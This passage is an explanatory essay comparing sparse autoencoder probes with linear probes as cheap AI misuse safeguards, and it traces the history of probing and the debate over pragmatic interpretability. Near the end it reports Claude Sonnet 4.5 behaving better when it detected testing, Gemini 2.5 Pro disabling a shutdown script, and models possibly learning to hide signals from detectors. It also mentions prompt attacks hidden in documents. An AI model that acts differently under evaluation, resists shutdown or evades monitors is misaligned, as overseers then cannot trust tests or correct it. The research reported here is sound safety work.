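The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training examples. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had predicted it would be better.

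They suspected that the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without any of the chat model's answers. Fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half the gap. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well as fine-tuning, and adding the probes' training prompts to that data made no clear difference.

The SAE probes had almost no room to improve on a score of 0.999. The team would have counted even a close result as encouraging, but the SAE probes didn't achieve one.

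### Information lost in the rewriting

An SAE probe can fail because it uses too few features or because the SAE has lost information the probe needs. To distinguish these causes, the team trained linear probes on the activations that the SAE reconstructs from all its active features.

| SAE | Loss on training data | Loss on similar test data | Loss on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
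| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The figures measure how much worse the probe did on reconstructed activations than on the originals. If they are differences in AUROC, as the rest of the study suggests, the original SAE reduced AUROC on unfamiliar data from about 0.999 to 0.951. The probe would then score a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one nearly 5% of the time, up from about 0.1%.

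The reconstruction therefore kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but lost some of the information the linear probe needed to classify new ones. This can happen because an SAE is trained to keep the total error small. If harmful intent accounts for only a small part of the activations, the SAE can reconstruct it badly without adding much to that error.

The lost information may not explain the whole gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may represent accidental patterns as clearly as relevant ones. For example, only the harmless collection contained questions in an early version of the data, so a feature that seemed to detect question marks was one of the best at separating the two collections. Smith and colleagues think several of these causes probably contributed.

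The SAE probe took little compute to run. Each Gemma Scope feature is a weighted sum with its own threshold, so a probe on 20 selected features needs only about as much arithmetic as 20 linear probes, though someone has to train the full SAE first.

The team called the results disheartening but not enough on their own to justify a change of direction. It gave SAE research a lower priority because other groups had also reported failures, including failed attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. Apollo Research had found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The DeepMind researchers turned to comparing models, interpreting model organisms of deception and studying models that reason before answering. They also suggested using linear probes for cheap monitoring, ten months before the company's paper on probes for Gemini.

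### Four difficult conditions

Failure on one task might only reflect a poor choice of task, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on the front page, whether an athlete played basketball, and whether one sentence followed from another. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent.

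The researchers mainly used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with logistic regression, which produces a linear probe, and four other standard classifiers, including small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know what a developer would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods already available. In their main test, they chose the method with the best validation score, first without SAE probes and then with them, and compared the two choices on separate test data:

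gain = AUROC of the method chosen with SAE probes available − AUROC of the method chosen without them

The gain can be negative. For example, if an SAE probe scores 0.91 on the validation data but 0.88 on the test data, and logistic regression scores 0.90 on both, the developer will choose the SAE probe and lose 0.02 on the test data.

With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit there, so they also tested four harder conditions:

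| Condition | What changed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | best method with and without SAE probes |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | best method with and without SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | up to half of the training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | 8 datasets with translations, altered names or harder examples | one SAE probe against logistic regression |

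SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of the settings tested, though they did better on some individual datasets. Logistic regression also performed better than SAE probes when the inputs changed.

An SAE probe can fail because its feature is narrower than its label suggests. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

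The comparison may slightly favour the ordinary methods, because Kantamneni and colleagues used one layer throughout, chosen because those methods did best there. They also point out that SAEs have possible uses besides probing. However, across eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, newer designs showed no statistically significant improvement in probing over older ones.

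### How stronger baselines removed the gains

Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024, on synthetic data about biological weapons. It took the highest value of each SAE feature anywhere in the prompt and trained a classifier on those values. For comparison, it trained another classifier on the highest value of each raw activation.

Taking the highest value across the prompt works much better for SAE features than for raw activations. The highest value of a pathogen feature shows how strongly that topic appeared at its strongest point in the prompt. A single raw activation usually has no clear meaning. The highest values of thousands of raw activations also come from different tokens, so the combined list may not resemble the model's state at any one token.

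When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2% when both used only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when they added an attention probe on the raw activations, which can also combine information from many tokens.

The paper describes this experiment as using 60 datasets, but the three percentages exactly match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. With so few wins, the precise percentages are not very reliable, but the experiment does show that a weak baseline can create much of an apparent advantage.

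The same thing happened when the researchers used SAEs to look for faults in data. One feature responded to ungrammatical text and often conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. For example, CoLA labelled "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical. The researchers checked 1,000 of the labels against the majority vote of three language models, which differed from 25% of them. Kantamneni and colleagues then found that they could also find the mislabelled sentences with logistic regression.

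SAEs did keep one advantage on the mislabelled examples, where the single grammar feature was more accurate than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 features. This is plausible because the SAE learned the feature without CoLA's labels, so it couldn't learn their mistakes. Across all the examples, however, the classifiers were about equally accurate.

### Do these tests measure understanding?

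Sam Marks, who led Anthropic's auditing experiment with hidden objectives, objected to the conclusion drawn from such tests. He argued that they measure whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few reasonable concepts. Because that might be false, even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce a better classifier.

Nanda replied that DeepMind's decision was based on several failures and on known defects of SAEs, with the probing result as only one factor. He also thought SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted slightly worse performance, but he took the large gap as a sign that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. Either harmful intent wasn't a natural concept for the model, or the SAEs were bad at finding it.

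Marks is right that a failed sparse probe doesn't prove that its features are meaningless. The reconstruction test is more direct evidence of a defect, because a complete decomposition wouldn't lose information that a linear probe can use. Marks accepts poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of SAEs. But the original comparison is the relevant one for the cost of a safeguard, because an operator who needs a classifier has little reason to pay for an SAE if a linear probe works better, even if the SAE's features may reveal something about the model.

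Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people choose which features a classifier may use based on their understanding of those features. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar, asking OpenAI's o1 to rank features by the relevance of their descriptions and removing the least relevant. Keeping only the most relevant of eight features improved results on changed inputs in two of three tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but recovered only a small part of the performance lost when the inputs changed.

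Marks and his colleagues had earlier applied the approach he proposes to a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies but partly relies on gender. They used SAE features to remove that reliance without needing examples that separate gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks acknowledges that the task was therefore easier than expected, but he still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists.

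### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes what the company calls the first known enterprise use of SAEs to guard a language model. The SAE-based filter checks English and Japanese messages for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses, so that Rakuten can remove these details before processing the messages further.

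For privacy reasons, Goodfire could not train on real customers' data, so it used messages that a language model wrote without access to Rakuten's real ones. The real messages turned out to vary more in format and length, and a good score on the synthetic messages was therefore not enough to show that a classifier would work on real data.

The probes read activations from Llama 3.1 8B, which Goodfire ran alongside Rakuten's main model only for this purpose. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese text, then trained a classifier to label each token from its SAE features. For comparison, it also trained ordinary probes on the raw activations, one attention probe on the raw activations, and another on the SAE features.

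On real messages, the SAE probe found more of the personal data than any other probe, and its performance fell much less between synthetic and real data than that of the ordinary probe on raw activations. The attention probes came closer to the SAE probe but still did worse, even after extensive tuning. This surprised Goodfire's researchers because they knew of the earlier results from DeepMind and from Kantamneni and colleagues.

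They suggest several reasons for the difference. The change from synthetic to real data may have been larger than in earlier tests, and their SAE had fewer features for each activation. Their classifier also had to label individual tokens, while the earlier ones judged whole prompts. Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. On English-only synthetic data, the SAE probe did not beat the ordinary one.

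Another possible reason is that the SAE had learned from a lot of ordinary Japanese text, while the ordinary probe learned only from the synthetic messages. If so, SAEs could be useful wherever unlabelled text is plentiful but companies can't collect realistic labelled examples.

### A saving that depends on the comparison

According to Goodfire, the SAE probe cost about one-tenth as much as prompting GPT-5 Mini and one five-hundredth as much as prompting Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. Its F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to find the personal data.

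These results show that the activations contain information that a simple prompt doesn't bring out. But the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the off-the-shelf model it was compared with had only a prompt. The jump from 51% to 96% therefore reflects both the training and the use of activations.

Goodfire also tested a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained on the same task. It equalled the SAE probe when a correct answer had to mark exactly the right text, and did better when marking at least half of it was enough. This changes the cost comparison considerably:

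| Alternative to the SAE probe | Accuracy compared with the SAE probe | Saving from using the SAE probe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, prompted | comparable | about 500-fold |
| GPT-5 Mini, prompted | comparable | about 10-fold |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | much worse | small, because the probe writes no answer |
| Ordinary probe on Llama 3.1 8B | worse on real messages | none |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa | equal or better | probably none |

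Goodfire doesn't give DeBERTa's cost, so the last entry is an inference from its smaller size. An operator deciding between the two prompted models would presumably choose the cheaper one, so even without DeBERTa, 10-fold would be a better estimate than 500-fold.

Goodfire states that the saving also applies to ordinary probes, because both they and SAE probes use the same small model. The SAE improves accuracy on unfamiliar data but does not reduce cost, and it adds a little computation. This SAE keeps only the most active features, so it has to calculate all 32,768 to find them. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so this takes 2 × 4,096 × 32,768, or about 270 million operations per token.

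The Llama model itself requires far more computation, roughly 6 billion operations per token to reach layer 12 of 32, where the SAE reads its activations. Anthropic and Google avoid this extra computation by reading activations from the model that answers the user. Rakuten probably couldn't do the same, because it wanted to remove personal data before the main model processed the message. Most of the saving over GPT-5 Mini and Claude Opus 4.1 therefore comes from using a smaller model that writes no answer, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa can save money in the same way.

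Goodfire's best argument for probes is that they can share one model. Once Rakuten runs Llama 3.1 8B, it can add detectors for other problems with almost no extra computation and without retraining the existing ones. If each fine-tuned alternative had 400 million parameters, for example, it would need about 0.8 billion operations per token, so the shared Llama model would use less computation with about eight or more detectors. But a company could also train one small model to detect several things, although Goodfire warns that extending it might make it worse at what it already detects.

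Goodfire has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells interpretability tools. It published the unfavourable DeBERTa comparison anyway, which makes its account more credible. But outsiders can't repeat the test on Rakuten's messages. The task also concerns privacy rather than dangerous misuse. Someone who types a phone number into a chat usually isn't trying to hide it, so the filter's success is weak evidence of how an SAE probe would handle jailbreaks.

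### Prompt attacks and scarce examples

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study on public data, supports the earlier negative results. Fomin tested probes on 18 collections of harmless prompts and attacks, including instructions hidden in emails and other documents that an agent reads. Each collection was left out in turn, and probes trained on the rest were tested on it, rather than on new examples from the training collections.

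A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but only 0.912 on collections it hadn't seen. With SAE features, the AUROC on unseen collections was 0.838.

The SAE features came from layer 27 and the raw activations from layer 31, but this probably doesn't explain the difference. Raw activations from layer 27 had slightly better average accuracy on unseen collections than those from layer 31.

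A classifier can do well on collections it was trained on by recognising where a prompt came from, as with the brackets in DeepMind's data. Fomin trained classifiers to identify the source collection, and they were right 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 89% with raw activations. SAE features may therefore make this shortcut easier to learn, the opposite of what DeepMind's researchers had hoped.

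Fomin also used the features to find such shortcuts. For each feature, he calculated

r = the smallest value of (weight without one collection / weight with all collections)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the full classifier and 0.2 when one collection is left out. Then r is 0.1, which means the feature depends heavily on that collection. Across the models tested, 28% to 44% of the most important SAE features were shortcuts by this kind of measure. Giving them less weight in explanations changed the list of the 20 most important features for about 98% of prompts. The adjusted explanations can help a developer understand why a classifier flagged a prompt, even when a linear probe on raw activations classifies prompts more accurately.

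When developers have too few examples of the behaviour they want to detect, adding negative examples may be a simpler remedy than using an SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained SAE probes and several ordinary kinds of probe to detect either spam or dishonest answers, using between 1 and 10 positive examples. Adding many negative examples, instead of keeping the classes balanced, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Companies usually have plenty of ordinary conversations to use as negative examples.

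Tyagi and Heimersheim also found no public SAEs for the Qwen3 models they used, and substituted transcoders for most of them. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, they found no public transcoders either. An operator of that model could train a linear probe straight away, but would have to pay to train an SAE before finding out whether it helped.

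## Whether interpretability can claim the saving, and whether it was the first

Anthropic and Google saved computation with ordinary probes, without using sparse autoencoders or circuit tracing. Interpretability researchers can still claim some credit, because they had used linear probes for years and several of them helped build the new safeguards. How much credit they deserve depends partly on history, which the papers' references and author lists document fairly well, and partly on what counts as interpretability.

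### From measuring instrument to safeguard

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied what each layer of an image classifier contributes. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that recognises objects in photographs, a probe on the input image was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell almost steadily from layer to layer and reached 31% at the last one they tested.

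This looks odd at first, because a layer can't add information about the image. If a network turns an image X into activations Y, and those into later activations Z, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Later layers do better because they rearrange the information so that a weighted sum can use it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of raw code. The code contains more information, but only the photograph would warn anyone in time. A safety probe relies on the same rearranging.

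Alain and Bengio mostly used probes to predict the categories the network was trained on, but pointed out that one could probe for any other property. Later researchers probed language models for grammatical structure, and Burns, Ye and colleagues searched activations for information about whether a statement is true. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues used ideas from cognitive neuroscience to study how models represent honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking.

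The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the method into two steps. Researchers compare a model's activations on contrasting pairs of inputs to locate a concept, then change the activations to steer the model. A monitoring probe needs only the first step.

The first published figures for the compute that probes use as safeguards came in 2025, from Anthropic's study of reused computation and from McKenzie and colleagues, roughly nine years after Alain and Bengio's October 2016 paper. Anthropic's first figures from live traffic date from December 2025.

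Those nine years are weak evidence of how long interpretability takes to produce a saving, because for most of that time there was hardly anything to save. Meta's Llama Guard, an early language model trained as a safety classifier, dates from 2023. Anthropic published the computing overhead of its separate classifiers in January 2025, and only 11 months later it was using real traffic to measure a system that included a probe and needed less computation.

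### Who built the probes

Anthropic calls probes "a technique that builds on our interpretability research" in its announcement of the new system, but doesn't name the research. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues cites five earlier works when it introduces linear probes, including work by Alain and Bengio and by Zou and colleagues. None of the five is a study of circuits or SAEs.

The links between people are stronger. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of an influential 2023 SAE paper, led the probe's methodology and evaluation. Andrew Persic led the infrastructure work, and Jordan Abderrachid contributed to both. Ethan Perez and Mrinank Sharma, who helped supervise the project, had co-written Anthropic's 2024 study of SAE features as classifiers.

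That study found that probes work better when they always read the same token position, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues cite this as their reason for trying a suffix probe. But Anthropic put a different design into production.

At Google, the overlap is larger. Eight people wrote DeepMind's post on the disappointing SAE probes, and four of them (Arthur Conmy, János Kramár, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah) also co-wrote the Gemini paper, which has seven authors. Of the paper's other three authors, Joshua Engels had co-written *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and Bilal Chughtai had worked on deception probes. Kramár has also published posts on the forum LessWrong about training SAEs and tracing a model's behaviour to its components.

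SAE research also gave Google a useful probe design. According to Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe first appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which used it as a stronger baseline for testing SAE probes. McKenzie and colleagues then used it for monitoring, and the Gemini team built its selected probe on a version with several heads. Similarly, Smith and colleagues only discovered how well a linear probe detects harmful requests because they needed something to compare with their SAEs, and the result surprised them.

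These contributions are real, but they are by-products. The researchers were looking for interpretable features and found that their baseline was a good safeguard.

### An ordinary output layer

A sceptic can describe the same probe as transfer learning, without mentioning interpretability. In transfer learning, developers take a network trained for one task, keep most of its layers and train a new output layer for another. In their 2016 paper, Alain and Bengio cite a 2014 study by Donahue and colleagues that reused features from a network's last few layers in this way.

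The mathematics is the same too. Alain and Bengio's probe is a standard output layer:

f(h) = softmax(W·h + b)

With two classes, whose weighted sums are z₁ for "harmful" and z₀ for "harmless", softmax gives the harmful class a probability of

e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₀)) = σ(z₁ − z₀)

An engineer who had never read an interpretability paper could build the linear probe used in the safeguards by training a two-class output layer on the same activations and labels.

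Engineers had also previously shared computation between a model and its safety classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues retrained a layer that branches off from the guarded model, and for this design they cite work by Glaese and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues, which they date to 2021 and 2022.

A rough estimate suggests that sharing layers would have delivered only about a quarter of the probe's saving. On the conversion used earlier, Anthropic's text-only cascade adds about 6.6% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and the probe cascade adds 0.8%. A cascade with a retrained layer as its first stage would add about 5.1% at the same escalation rate, including an illustrative 4.25% for the layer itself. It would therefore have saved about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 for the probe. The estimate is rough because it combines figures for different models.

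Engineers could also have simplified the retrained layer until only a linear classifier was left. The idea was public by January 2025, when Sharma and colleagues mentioned linear probes, but they lacked evidence that probes could protect against universal jailbreaks as well as separate classifiers do. People with a background in interpretability supplied much of that evidence over the following year and probably made the saving happen sooner, but someone else would very likely have tried probes if they had not.

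Other parts of the production systems come from elsewhere in machine learning. For example, Kramár and colleagues trace cascades to 2001 work by Viola and Jones.

| Part of the safeguard | Earlier work it builds on | Purpose of that work |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on activations | Alain and Bengio, 2016 | diagnosing networks |
| Attention over tokens (Google) | Kantamneni and colleagues, 2025 | testing SAE probes |
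| Highest average over a short window (Google) | McKenzie and colleagues, 2025, with precedents in text classification from 2011 and 2014 | monitoring and text classification |
| Cascade (both companies) | Viola and Jones, 2001 | general machine learning |
| Combining two classifiers' scores (Anthropic) | research on ensembles since at least 2000 | general machine learning |

### Does a working probe explain anything?

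In its announcement, Anthropic says that Claude's activations on a dubious request reflect something like "this seems harmful", and compares them to gut intuitions. The probe's success doesn't show that this is true. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether their own probe had found a single concept of harmful intent or a mixture of many other concepts.

An earlier result from Alain and Bengio gives a reason for caution, because it shows that a probe can work well on features the network never learned. When they put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2%, even though the layers contained only random numbers.

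Probes can be valuable without explaining how a model works, just as thermometers were important to physics without explaining heat. Probes have also taught researchers that, in neural networks generally, a weighted sum of activations can often detect quite abstract properties. Both safeguards depend on this finding, which is about how models represent information, although it doesn't explain how they compute answers.

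Whether probes against misuse count as interpretability depends partly on the definition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind on 1 December 2025, defines interpretability as understanding or explaining a model's behaviour, and calls it "mechanistic" if it uses the model's weights or activations. Misuse probes use activations for a different purpose, so the team classes them as "model internals" instead. Some of the people who built Gemini's probes therefore don't consider them interpretability in the strict sense, though they now see such work as part of their job.

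The survey of representation engineering places probing closer to mechanistic interpretability, listing them as separate approaches to explaining language models. Anthropic goes further and credits a whole research programme with a technique that the programme didn't invent.

Under the strict definition, none of the saving counts as a result of interpretability. Under the broad one, the probe's part of the reduction at Anthropic counts, which is 8-fold at most, but the earlier gains from newer models and the text-only cascade do not. The broad definition is closer to ordinary usage. Even so, it would be misleading to suggest that tracing circuits or training SAEs made these safeguards cheaper, because the only clear contributions from that work were experienced people and well-tested baselines.

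### Rival claims to be first

Interpretability had practical successes long before 2025. Chris Potts of Stanford University lists several in his essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new method of analysing image classifiers to find the best one of its time. More recently, the discovery of "induction heads", components that help a language model continue patterns it has already seen, led to better versions of an alternative type of language model. These examples show that interpretability has been useful, but they improved the performance of AI systems and did not make any safeguard cheaper.

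In 2024, Andy Zou, first author of *Representation Engineering*, and his colleagues introduced a closer rival, short-circuiting, which fine-tunes a model with a penalty based on its own activations so that it resists jailbreaks. Because the protection is part of the model, it needs no monitor, and it would save even more than a probe if it could replace a separate classifier. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that the company Grey Swan still used additional classifiers alongside short-circuiting, and they don't cite a before-and-after price for any product.

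Rakuten's filter for personal data was in use in 2025 and may have preceded Anthropic's December figures. Someone who counts privacy as AI safety and accepts prompted language models as the comparison could reasonably put Rakuten first.

Google might also have a claim to the first saving. Kramár and colleagues don't say when the probes were deployed in Gemini, so that could have happened before Anthropic's shadow deployment. But without production figures, Google can't show what its probes saved.

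Another candidate concerns safety but not cost. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, because the model often detected that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. Researchers led by Jack Lindsey found a direction in the activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. Google DeepMind's team considers this an unusually clear success and can't think of a method that would have worked better.

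It is arguably a more important achievement than a cheaper classifier, since the original test result was misleading. However, the subtracted direction might have contained something related to misalignment, in which case the edit could have caused some of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. DeepMind's researchers don't think that happened.

The results from Anthropic's production system therefore have a good claim to be the first published measurement, on live traffic, of a cheaper safeguard against dangerous misuse that reads activations. A broader claim would be easy to dispute.

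### Pragmatists and their critics

The probes appeared during an argument about what interpretability researchers should work on. Nanda's team had once hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but by the end of 2025 it had given up that goal, at least for its own work. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

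The team's best argument comes from its own experience with SAEs. For much of 2024, the team judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the researchers couldn't tell what an improvement meant, because nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. They learned far more from practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

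They now recommend choosing a "proxy task" that can be measured on today's models and where success would be evidence of progress towards a larger safety goal. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and limiting open-ended exploration to about two weeks before checking whether it has led anywhere.

One of their examples didn't involve activations. While working through a set of mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like a desire for self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it clearly that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

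The programme aims to develop methods that the team hopes will help with more dangerous systems later, rather than to save money. It values proxy tasks because they show whether a method works. The team distinguishes this approach from applied interpretability, in which a present-day task such as monitoring for misuse is the goal in itself.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied four days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post giving his personal views. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can work, but each test reveals little, and the overall picture may be wrong. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing. He also argues that future AI will probably be very different from today's, and that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about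 to fail.

Gao disputes the idea that ambitious interpretability research has no way to measure progress. Researchers can test whether a proposed circuit is enough to produce a behaviour by disabling everything outside it. A well-known 2022 study needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. His team's recent circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

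The comparison somewhat favors the newer work, as Gao acknowledges, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 study explained an existing one. He hopes the approach will eventually produce a fully interpretable model comparable to GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and that this will help researchers understand larger ones. Nanda's team is wary of such small models because their quirks may not carry over to the systems that matter. This is probably the main disagreement between the two sides that evidence could settle.

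One reader of Gao's post objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding is unattainable. Networks also compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experiments on circuits hard to interpret. Another reader defended the ambitious approach with an argument that applies to probes. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a detector, it may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. Someone who understood what caused the behaviour could try to correct that cause.

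The comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* were just as divided. One critic, citing Newton and Darwin, argued that the most important scientific discoveries could hardly have been justified in advance by their likely uses. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks the field already has plenty of them because such work is so appealing. Another critic, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems in AI safety, called the retreat from reverse engineering entirely foreseeable.

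A more recent objection is that the pragmatic approach could fail at both of its aims. In a 2026 blog post, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that researchers who work with a model's internals take on extra cost and complexity, then have to compete with simpler methods that avoid both. If only measurable gains count, projects that improve understanding without improving a score will die out.

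Yogesh's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into readable text. Anthropic warns that these translations may describe things the activations don't contain. The tool might therefore explain the activations incorrectly and mislead people who use it for monitoring.

Misuse probes mostly avoid the first half of this trap because they are cheaper than competing methods. But they illustrate the second half, since a team could spend years improving its probes without learning much more about how the model works.

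The saving therefore gives the pragmatists a good example of a simple method that worked, but it doesn't refute Gao. Misuse probes succeeded on a problem for which developers could label thousands of examples, whereas Gao is concerned with problems such as scheming, where a model's outward behaviour may not show what it is doing. The saving may even weaken the case for outside funding of probes, because companies that cut their own costs with them have good reason to fund that work themselves. Research into how models compute their answers doesn't bring an immediate return, so it is more likely to depend on funders who are willing to wait.
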